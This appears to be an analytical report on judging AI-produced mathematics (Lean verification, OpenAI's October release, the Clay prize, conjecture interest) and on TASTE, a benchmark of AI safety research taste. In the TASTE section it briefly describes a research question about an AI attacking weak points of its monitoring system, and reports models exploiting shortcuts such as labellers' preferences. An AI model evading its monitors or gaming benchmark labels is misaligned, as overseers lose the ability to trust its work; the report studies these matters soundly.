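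Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof rules out many slips, because they would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. For example, if one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. But a proof doesn't rule out slips that make a theorem easier to prove, as in the twin prime example. If one category on the list were accidentally broad enough to include every group, the classification would be trivial to prove.

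Slips that make a statement false can cause trouble too, because they let somebody "disprove" a famous conjecture. This could have happened to the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires one, and an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on whatever value Lean assigned. If that value had been zero, the formal version would have been false even if the hypothesis is true. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem, and two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98. Mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1.

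Another way to check a statement is to derive something simpler from it. Fukui describes how Sutherland connected Alpöge's theorem to inequalities about whole numbers that are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

and σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n. People can check that Lean states this inequality correctly without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

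### OpenAI's 372 problems

In the Riemann case, other people had written and checked the statement before Alpöge proved it. OpenAI had much more discretion over its October 2026 release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100).

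These labels are OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, but says the group advised on how to release the results. Leech and colleagues add that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so by OpenAI's count it fully solved around 6% of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed.

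Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of results had a complete Lean certificate, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 12 November, Buzzard had counted in more detail and found that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

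For many of the papers, nobody had yet worked through all four of Buzzard's questions. He had no reason to expect any of the checks to fail.

The papers without Lean code are less certain. OpenAI warned in its description of the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within 24 hours. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

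Buzzard attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs are safer, because more than half of all the papers had no Lean code, and the three with the error could easily have been among them by chance.

Errors can also spread between papers. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have fractional solutions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. A complete Lean proof can use an unproved result only if it includes that result as an explicit assumption.

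One of the most surprising results in the release is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. It is also one of the easiest to trust. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a person can check the statement quickly.

### What a proof checker leaves to the referee

Even when the formal statement is right, a proof checker can't establish whether the proof is original or the theorem is important. ProofCouncil's Möbius band solution adapted Richard Schwartz's argument without citing him, and it would have been just as valid in Lean. Most theorems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, also need a referee to judge whether they matter.

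A machine check also leaves open whether anyone can learn from the proof. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs from 96 OpenAI projects with those in Mathlib. Mathematicians usually state an intermediate claim because it marks a useful step or because they will need it again. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Mathlib is an edited library, which makes the comparison demanding, and OpenAI's projects also came with papers in ordinary mathematical language. Still, the code is probably a poor way to learn why these theorems are true.

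On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude released a 112,827-line version of the Riemann proof, about 1/150 the length of the original. According to its description, no mathematician has read it through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three other mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration whose goals include producing a readable proof.

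Finally, someone must decide who deserves the credit. According to Fukui, Alpöge credits Claude with a decisive choice in the argument. Whoever eventually explains the proof may be someone else. OpenAI, by contrast, listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its October papers, which Benjamin Friedman calls highly unusual in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

### Who gets the Clay prize

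As of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had neither awarded nor refused its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published that day, the institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but defended the principles behind them.

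The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for awarding a prize. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal, and at least two years must then pass. The solution must also gain general acceptance among mathematicians and satisfactorily answer the official problem. The institute judges the last two conditions in its "sole discretion". It does not have to explain its decisions, and it normally keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years. Outsiders will therefore be unable to check how the institute awards the prize, although they can rerun the checks on Alpöge's proof.

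The institute may relax its publication standards if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, which should be easy to establish here. But the two-year wait starts only when the solution is published, so unless the institute changes its rules, it can't award the prize before December 2028, even if the solution is published immediately.

The rules allow the institute to pay one person, several solvers or their heirs, and do not mention AI. On a natural reading, Claude can't receive the money, but it is less clear whether Alpöge would count as the sole solver. The institute can also include people whose earlier work is crucial to a solution, and it can award nothing if it can't settle who deserves the credit. The rules would therefore permit anything from the full million for Alpöge to no prize.

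Grigori Perelman is a partial precedent. He posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote the long accounts that convinced the field, but the institute still awarded the prize to Perelman, who declined it in 2010. If the institute follows the same approach, whoever writes the first readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis will not displace Alpöge. However, Perelman understood his argument and did the work without an AI.

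### Whether mathematicians still have to understand the proof

Fukui argues that once people have agreed on a formal statement and its assumptions, checking a proof no longer requires peer review. He proposes a public registry of formally stated problems, where anyone could submit a proof for a program to check. People would still use discretion in writing the statements, but they would do so before knowing whose proof their choices would help.

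The strongest evidence for this view is a proof that referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalise the proof, and the project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability".

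Fukui thinks that formalising ordinary papers is still expensive, and that they often have no formal statement agreed in advance. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, is more optimistic. He has written instructions for checking one's own papers in Lean, and thinks any mathematician who pays for a leading AI model can follow them. But when authors also write the formal statement, somebody else should check that it matches the paper's claim.

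Other mathematicians think checking is not enough. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but says this is "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. The same is true of most refereed papers, since mathematicians routinely rely on results they have not checked. With Lean, they can at least rerun the check if their computer has enough memory. Sutherland estimates that the Riemann proof needs roughly 100 GB. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to use one that Anthropic lent him. Ideally, checkers would not depend on the company whose work they are checking, and for the Riemann proof dozens of people compiled the code.

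A better argument for understanding is that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand. If nobody knows why a method works, it is hard to adapt to the next problem. Fukui agrees and calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt", but he doesn't think anyone has to supply that explanation before calling the theorem true.

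Both views can be right because they are about different kinds of acceptance. A number theorist who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof can use it now. The Clay Institute has a reason to wait, because it wants its prizes to reward mathematics that people understand. But the wait no longer helps much with finding errors. If mathematicians find one in the next two years, it will almost certainly be in somebody's explanation of the proof, and the theorem will still stand.

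## Judging whether a conjecture or problem matters

Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for over a century, so nobody had to ask whether Alpöge and Claude had picked a worthwhile problem. A new conjecture from an AI system has no such history of interest. First Proof tests AI only on proofs because it has no way yet to test whether AI can find good conjectures, definitions and frameworks, which Abouzaid and colleagues consider at least as important.

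Conjectures are easy to produce. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems at will, for example by asking for a very distant digit of pi. Most such problems don't help us understand other questions, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying to solve them.

### Filtering out true but useless statements

According to *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024), a systematic search for conjectures about graphs (networks of points joined by lines) produces an enormous number of statements that hold for every graph in the database but are uninformative. Siemion Fajtlowicz faced this problem in the 1980s with his conjecture-making program, Graffiti. *The Optimist* (2024) describes his solution, which was to keep a new bound only if it was tighter than all the earlier ones for at least one graph in the program's database.

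Suppose we want upper bounds on a graph's independence number, which is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. The database contains a triangle, a star with three arms and a pentagon. The program considers three bounds in order, all of them true for every graph that has at least one line:

- A: the number of points minus 1
- B: the number of points minus the fewest lines meeting at any point
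- C: the number of points minus the most lines we can pick without any two sharing a point

| | Triangle | Star | Pentagon | Path of four points (not in the database) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bound A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bound B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bound C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The program accepts A because there is nothing to compare it with. B is tighter for the triangle and the pentagon, so the program accepts B too. A now adds nothing, so the program removes it from the list but stores it in case someone refutes B. C is never tighter than B on these three graphs, so the program rejects it.

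That would be a pity, because C gives the exact answer for every bipartite graph (one whose points split into two groups, with lines only between the groups). This follows from Kőnig's theorem, a classic result in graph theory. If the database had included the path, C would have been kept. So whoever chooses the database has some influence over which conjectures people see.

Using the filter also assumes that somebody cares about the independence number. Graffiti did well partly because people applied it to quantities that researchers were already studying. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) recounts that Graffiti's conjectures attracted well-known mathematicians, including Paul Erdős.

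### The Birch test

The number theorist Bryan Birch suggested a mathematical counterpart to the Turing test, which Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev then formalised, according to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026). To pass, a discovery made with AI has to meet three criteria, which *Mathematics* (2025) summarises:

- **Automatic:** no human chooses the data, the literature or the algorithm.
- **Interpretable:** the statement means something to a human expert.
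- **Non-trivial:** the conjecture matters to the scientific community.

Good records are enough to settle the first criterion, and an expert can usually settle the second by reading the statement. The third, non-triviality, requires judgement. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) leaves that judgement to the whole field, counting a conjecture as non-trivial if the community of experts will work on it. This avoids relying on one panel's taste, but it can take years, and experts may work on a conjecture because it is well publicised.

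Under this rule, a conjecture can also fail because it is too easy to prove. Some AI-assisted results about knots were "novel, interesting, and precise" but failed because mathematicians readily proved them or because they had not become influential enough. The rule will seem stranger as AI gets better at proofs. If one system poses a good conjecture and another proves it the same day, the conjecture could fail because no human community ever worked on it.

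In 2024, the murmuration conjectures, about unexpected patterns in number theory, came closest to passing the test. They were precise and prompted work by many experts, so they presumably failed the "automatic" criterion. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, He (2026) calls 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid, but still knows of no major conjecture raised by AI that passes the test.

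*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* tries to quantify non-triviality. It tests conjectures generated by a program called HypothesiX, which produced 792, only about 420 of them distinct. The paper concedes that judging novelty and significance often still takes a human. It also mentions a project in which about 3,700 of 12,000 machine-made conjectures were "valid and non-trivial". "Non-trivial" there can't mean that experts were working on all 3,700. Because the term has more than one meaning, it helps to check which one applies when a system is said to produce non-trivial conjectures.

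### How far people and models agree on what is interesting

*Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (2024) calls the interest of a conjecture "inherently subjective". If interest were entirely subjective, people's ratings of it would hardly agree. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Matter of Interest* with school contest problems, which are not conjectures but are easier to find raters for. They asked 63 people with college mathematics to rate ten problems each from 0 to 100, and gave 12 language models the same task.

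When the researchers split the people into two halves, one half's average ratings predicted 72% of the variation in the other's. The models' averages predicted between 48% and 78% of the variation in the full group's. The higher figure doesn't show that the best models predict people better than people do, because half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group. If 72% is the raw figure, without a correction for splitting the group, even a perfect model would predict about 92% of the variation in the whole group's average. The problems also included "What is 28 + 13?" as a deliberately dull control, which may have made agreement easier.

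The models did worse at reproducing how much people differ. For each problem, Mishra and colleagues measured how far one set of ratings would have to move to match another. The distance averaged 9.5 points between two halves of the human group and 21.2 between people and GPT-5. Reasoning models also rated problems as interesting almost exactly when they rated them as difficult, while people separated the two much more. Such a model might therefore give a high interest rating to a problem that is difficult but dull, such as finding Tao's distant digit of pi.

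Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, uses choices mathematicians have already made instead of asking them for ratings. Some theorems in Lean's library Mathlib appear among the main results in a file's documentation, on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or under a name of their own. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features of a theorem's statement and proof, such as their lengths. It ranked a main result above another theorem from the same subfield in 78% of pairs, and the figure for listed and named theorems was 83%. A language model given only the statements scored 76–81%.

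The three groups of people behind these choices valued much the same things. They favoured theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on several subfields. A single set of weights for all three groups kept 91–99% of what the model could predict about each. Algebraists and probabilists did not need separate weights, although individual authors had small, stable preferences. This is the best evidence so far that mathematicians share a sense of what is interesting. But the 91–99% covers only the part of their taste that these features can express, and people may well disagree about the rest.

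This evidence is also about theorems, and much of it doesn't apply to conjectures, which have no proof to measure. In ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone are barely better than chance at identifying the results that authors put in their introductions (53% of pairs, against 67% for a language model).

A system that makes conjectures also has to choose between similar versions of the same idea. To test this, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. This small gain disappeared on types of variant missing from the training data.

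Definitions were even harder to judge. The features ranked a main definition above another one in 61% of pairs, and the language model did so in 55%. How much later work used the definition was a better guide (68%), but this isn't known when a definition is new. The difficulty of judging definitions is a good reason for First Proof to stick to proofs.

### One expert's list of open problems

The importance of an old open problem is easier to judge than that of a new conjecture, because mathematicians have had time to form a view of it. This makes old problems attractive for measuring AI progress, but someone still has to decide which ones are important enough to use.

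Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that it had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom chose the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a human, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call this "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom.

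Without this selection, counting solved Erdős problems would have greatly overestimated how often AI was solving important ones. AI had already solved many problems from the website, but a lot of them were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Bloom estimates that only three to five were of the same calibre as the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The list also has a bias in the other direction, because it contains only problems that were still open in August 2026. It therefore leaves out the famous ones that AI had already solved, such as the unit distance conjecture. As with First Proof's problems, the easiest ones for AI were no longer in the set when the test began.

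GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems with one attempt and $300 for each, and four other models solved none. By 29 October, people and AI systems everywhere had solved 17, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The success rate on the same list is therefore 3% or 25%, depending on who may try and how much they may spend.

Even an expert's sense of a problem's difficulty can be a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of Bloom's choices, a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts run by Epoch AI, one of which cost $47. It solved none of 56 other problems on the list in 172 completed attempts.

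Adding more experts changes the list but doesn't remove the subjectivity. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how an editorial board chose problems for a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The board reviewed mathematicians' suggestions and required them to be at least "Moderately Interesting". Bloom, a board member, comments that "mathematical tastes differ widely in the community (and the editorial board)". The board also accepted only problems whose solutions a computer can check without a formal proof, such as an explicit example of a graph. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, most open problems are not of this kind.

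### Counting mentions or asking AI

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. This ranking relies on the habits of thousands of authors, so no single person's taste determines it. It favours problems with a recognisable name, problems in large fields and problems that other papers use as assumptions. A deep question that only twenty people understand will rank low.

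ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models instead. The models compare pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical model turns their judgements into a ranking. ProofAtlas says this is "not an expert consensus". It defines importance to include fame, a problem's role in its field, and practical impact. Gangloff found that the language model's main advantage over simple features was its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and list as landmarks. An AI ranking may therefore partly reflect existing fame, so agreement between ProofAtlas and a count of mentions would not be strong evidence that either measures importance well.

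ProofAtlas also publishes uncertainty ranges, which it gets by refitting the ranking to 1,000 resamples of the comparisons. The ranges show how much a rank depends on a few inconsistent verdicts, but they can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results included apparent proofs for 90 of the ProofAtlas top 500, or 18%. The release covered 372 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI had tried, or about 9%. Even if OpenAI tried all of the top 500, its results covered only about 8% of the other problems it tried. AI therefore seems to have done at least twice as well on the problems that AI ranks as important. OpenAI may have used more computing power on those problems, or famous problems may have a larger literature to build on. The comparison is rough because the release includes partial solutions and one result can settle several entries on a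 list.

| List | Who decides | What it favours | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős (68) | Bloom | problems that look hard and interesting to one expert | 3% by the best model in the benchmark run, 25% by anyone from August to 29 October |
| Most-mentioned problems (100) | authors of papers | well-known problems in large fields | 32% in six months |
| ProofAtlas (500) | language models | fame, centrality and reach | 18% in OpenAI's October release |

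These percentages cover different periods and different efforts, so we can't tell from them which list is hardest. But they show how easily someone could make AI progress look fast or slow by choosing a particular list. It helps to settle on the list before anyone attempts the problems, as Bloom did, and to say who could try them and at what cost.

A fixed list of problems also becomes a worse measure of progress as AI solves more of it. Once AI has solved a quarter or a third of the problems, the rest are the ones it has failed to solve, so the rate of new solutions may drop even while the systems improve. Adding new problems would help, but Tao worries that AI is using up good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Somebody would also have to judge whether the new problems matter as much as the originals.

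## TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety researchers' preferences

Choosing between proposals for new research projects is hard because nobody has had long to assess them, whereas mathematicians have had decades to form a view of the famous open problems. The choice is especially hard in AI safety, the study of how to reduce risks from AI systems, because many projects concern systems that don't exist yet. AI companies want models to do more of this research, and a model that can't distinguish good projects from poor ones will waste a lot of work.

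Baig and colleagues released TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) in August 2026 to measure this skill. Each item is a pair of short proposals, and the model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, while other researchers matched it an estimated 77% of the time. Both numbers depend heavily on which pairs the team kept and who labelled them.

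### Proposals by one model

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, each in answer to one of 45 research questions. To produce the questions, the team started with 93 human-written proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude inferred what questions might have prompted them, and the team discarded some of these questions and added its own. One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI that targets the weak points of the system monitoring it. One of Claude's proposals was to test whether a model attacks more successfully after seeing transcripts of itself being monitored, or whether a description of the monitoring system is just as useful.

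For each question, Claude wrote 80 proposals. An AI grader, also Opus 4.6, kept the best of every four. A Claude agent then picked three of the remaining 20, aiming for variety and for similarity to the human-written proposals. The team had found that this similarity was a fair sign of quality. After some rewriting, this produced 135 proposals of a few hundred words each.

This selection probably made the test harder for models. The AI grader had removed many of the proposals that a model could identify as weak, so the remaining differences in quality are disproportionately ones that Opus 4.6 failed to detect or gave no weight. Opus 4.6 later scored 45% on the benchmark, below the 50% expected from guessing.

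### Scoring alone, then in pairs

The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged the three proposals for each question. They first worked alone and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea a junior research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

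The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, after which everyone revised their own scores. Partners didn't have to agree.

In the rubric, the team told researchers to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, because it thought all the proposals answered it well enough. It also told them not to penalise faults that are easy to fix, such as the choice of dataset. Nearly three-quarters of the scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals looked fairly similar to the researchers.

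Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. This was a good decision because in the experiment with NIH grant panels, discussion increased agreement within a panel but not between panels. The table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as someone in the other pair when the proposals answered the same question.

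| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed 53% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. The team emphasises a rise to 68% after discussion, but the first figure covers everyone's judgements and the second covers only confident ones. For the whole group, agreement between pairs fell by four points after discussion, which could easily be chance.

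Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% of 70 comparisons before discussion to 68% of 58 after. If discussion had no effect, a difference this large would appear nearly 30% of the time. The two groups also contain different judgements, because researchers could revise their confidence as well as their scores. Discussion may have raised agreement partly by making researchers less sure of judgements they had been wrong to feel sure about. That would still be useful for building a benchmark, where the aim is to find labels worth keeping.

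### Discussion or a simple average

Discussion takes time, so Baig and colleagues test in an appendix whether averaging would do as well. They average each confident researcher's first scores with the partner's first scores and check the result against the other pair. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for the confident researcher alone and well below the 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds information that the individual scores don't contain.

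That is plausible, because a partner can point out that you misread the proposal, while averaging your scores doesn't correct the mistake. But the averaged scores gave only 44 comparisons, so the difference could also be due to chance. Averaging was also at a disadvantage because it mixed a confident researcher's scores with those of a partner who may have been unsure.

Seven of the ten researchers made confident judgements after discussion, and all seven matched the other pair more often in these judgements than in their solo ones, but several contributed only two to four comparisons. The researcher labelled R1 contributed 30 of the 58 and improved only from 59% to 62%, while the other six together reached 75%. R1's small gain matters because R1 also supplied more of the benchmark's gold labels than anyone else.

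### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, the team took every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored, including pairs that answered different questions. A pair had to pass three filters:

1. The researcher reported strong confidence on both proposals after discussion.
2. The researcher's overall scores for them differed by at least two points.
3. Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

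The second filter, requiring a two-point gap, seems to matter a lot. Among confident judgements after discussion, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, and from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different questions. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons.

The first two filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then capped each proposal at ten pairs, which it describes as a judgement call. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and in 74 of those pairs the two proposals answer different questions.

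Each pair's gold label comes from a single researcher. R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels, two others supplied 27 and 14, and four of the ten researchers supplied none, so TASTE mostly measures how well a model matches the preferences of three people. Without the cap, R1 would have supplied 110 of 166 labels. The filters favour researchers who often feel confident and use the whole scale, since someone who gives every proposal a 2 or a 3 cannot produce a two-point gap.

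### How the team got 77%

The other researchers' scores can still show whether those preferences are widely shared. For many pairs that combine two questions, though, no suitable researcher had scored both proposals, so the team randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had judged it in the opposing pair, then compared the two scores. The higher-scoring proposal matched the gold label in 77% of the 85 pairs that weren't tied.

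The two scores often come from different people, so one proposal may have had a harsher scorer than the other. Baig and colleagues think this makes 77% a slight underestimate. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

Other evidence suggests that 77% is too high. Agreement is only about 70% on the 52 pairs that don't include any of the four most common proposals, which implies that it is between 85% and 90% on the rest. A few proposals on which most researchers agreed therefore raise the average considerably. The figure also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When the team removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

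The team also tested its filters on the same scores it then used to calculate the 77%, so the filters' apparent benefit may be partly luck. It collected judgements on another 24 questions from only four of the researchers, using a somewhat different process, but considered those data worse because agreement was much lower. A new group of researchers would probably match the labels less than 77% of the time.

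The filters use only the labeller's own confidence and scores, which avoids the serious problem of selecting pairs because other people agreed with their labels.

### Misreadings, forecasts and values

The peer review experiments couldn't show how much disagreement came from mistakes and how much from different values. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions, so they could look at the reasons people gave. Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, drew up a list of causes and assigned a main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

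| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
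| Other | 19% |

The first three causes account for 32% of the disagreements, and clearer writing or more reading time would probably have prevented many of them. Another 23% come from different expectations. These are disagreements about facts, and experiments could settle some of them, but nobody can yet check predictions about how future AI systems will behave. Only the 21% about how to weigh the criteria are clearly differences in values.

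This is more direct evidence than the peer review experiments provide, but the exact shares are uncertain because an AI model chose the categories and sorted the cases, and many disagreements have more than one cause. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The partner, citing earlier research, thought it wasn't novel and preferred another proposal, and both kept their rankings. Their disagreement could come from different values or from different knowledge of earlier work. People may also give a respectable reason for a hasty first impression, in which case the reported share of careless mistakes is too low.

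The team recommends that future projects give researchers proposals in their own narrow specialities. This should reduce disagreements about earlier work and about what would succeed. It might also make the labels look more reliable than they are, since people in the same speciality often share mistaken expectations.

### Nineteen models near chance

The models received the same rubric as the researchers and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first proposal. The team asked about each pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the estimates. It tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. The table shows six of them, with separate results for pairs that answer different questions and pairs that answer the same one.

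| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74), questions shown | Same question (18), question shown | Same question (18), question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

The standard error of a guesser's score on 92 independent pairs is

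√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or about 5 points, so 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. It is also the best of 19 models, and if 19 people each flipped a coin for every pair, the best of them would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The models' actual scores ran from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The headline scores therefore look almost exactly like coin flips. They give no good reason to think that any of these models is better than another.

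Some other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the team let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. It also got 62% on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals. Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, scored 56% on the full set but only 40% on those pairs, so its full score probably depended heavily on a few repeated proposals.

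Baig and colleagues point to Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions as a sign that future models could close the gap with people. That score is well above chance, but it is the highest of dozens in the table, and it fell to 61% when the questions were hidden. The models released after Fable 5 did not close the gap in the team's tests. Opus 5, released about six weeks later, scored 51% on the full set, and all three GPT-5.6 models scored 48%.

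### Effects of position and of the question

Some models gave different answers when the team swapped the order of the proposals. Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities moved by 25 percentage points on average, while Fable 5's moved by 4. But Qwen's also moved by 16 points when the team asked again in the same order, so general inconsistency, rather than a preference for one position, explains much of its shift. Models that were more sensitive to the order tended to score lower, even though the team averaged over both orders.

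The original question had a larger effect. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, the 19 models averaged 33% when they could see the question and 47% when they couldn't. Under the rubric, the models were supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but they often didn't. Fable 5 classified the explanations that five leading models gave for their choices. By its classification, how well a proposal answered the question decided 42% of their choices on same-question pairs and 5% on the others.

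A research group could easily fix this by hiding the question, but that only brought the models from below chance to about chance on these pairs. The habit therefore doesn't explain why they failed to do better than guessing.

The wording of the task also affected which model came first. When the team asked models for their own judgement instead of a prediction about a researcher, Fable 5 stayed at 60% while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. When models could see the rubric and examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, Kimi K3 reached 66%. The team decided against using examples for the main results because models used them to find shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

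That makes sense if the aim is to measure general research taste. But three people provided most of the benchmark's labels, so anyone can score higher by learning their preferences, and a model could do that during training. If scores on TASTE rise, it will be worth checking them against labels from people whose preferences the model hasn't been exposed to.

### What a perfect judge would score

The 77% on the team's chart is a human agreement rate, so a judge could score higher. If the labeller and the checker are equally accurate and make independent errors, a perfect judge would score about 87%.

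The two are probably not equally accurate, though, because the labels come from confident researchers who saw a large gap, while the researchers checking them could have any level of confidence. If the labeller is right with probability a and the checker with probability b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If b is 0.8, this equals 0.77 when a is 0.95, so a perfect judge would score 95%. But if the researchers share mistakes, their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are, and a perfect judge might score well below 87%.

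Errors in the labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the models' low scores. On 63 of the 92 pairs, the researchers in the opposing pair mostly backed the gold label. If researchers make errors independently and at the same rate, a label confirmed by one other researcher would be right about 98% of the time. On those 63 pairs, Fable 5 matched only 64% of the labels and Kimi K3 matched 57%.

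### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers spent 90 minutes individually scoring 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is very little time to judge a four-month project, and it probably explains some of the misreadings. The same experts might do much better with an hour per proposal, so calling the result "expert human performance" is somewhat generous.

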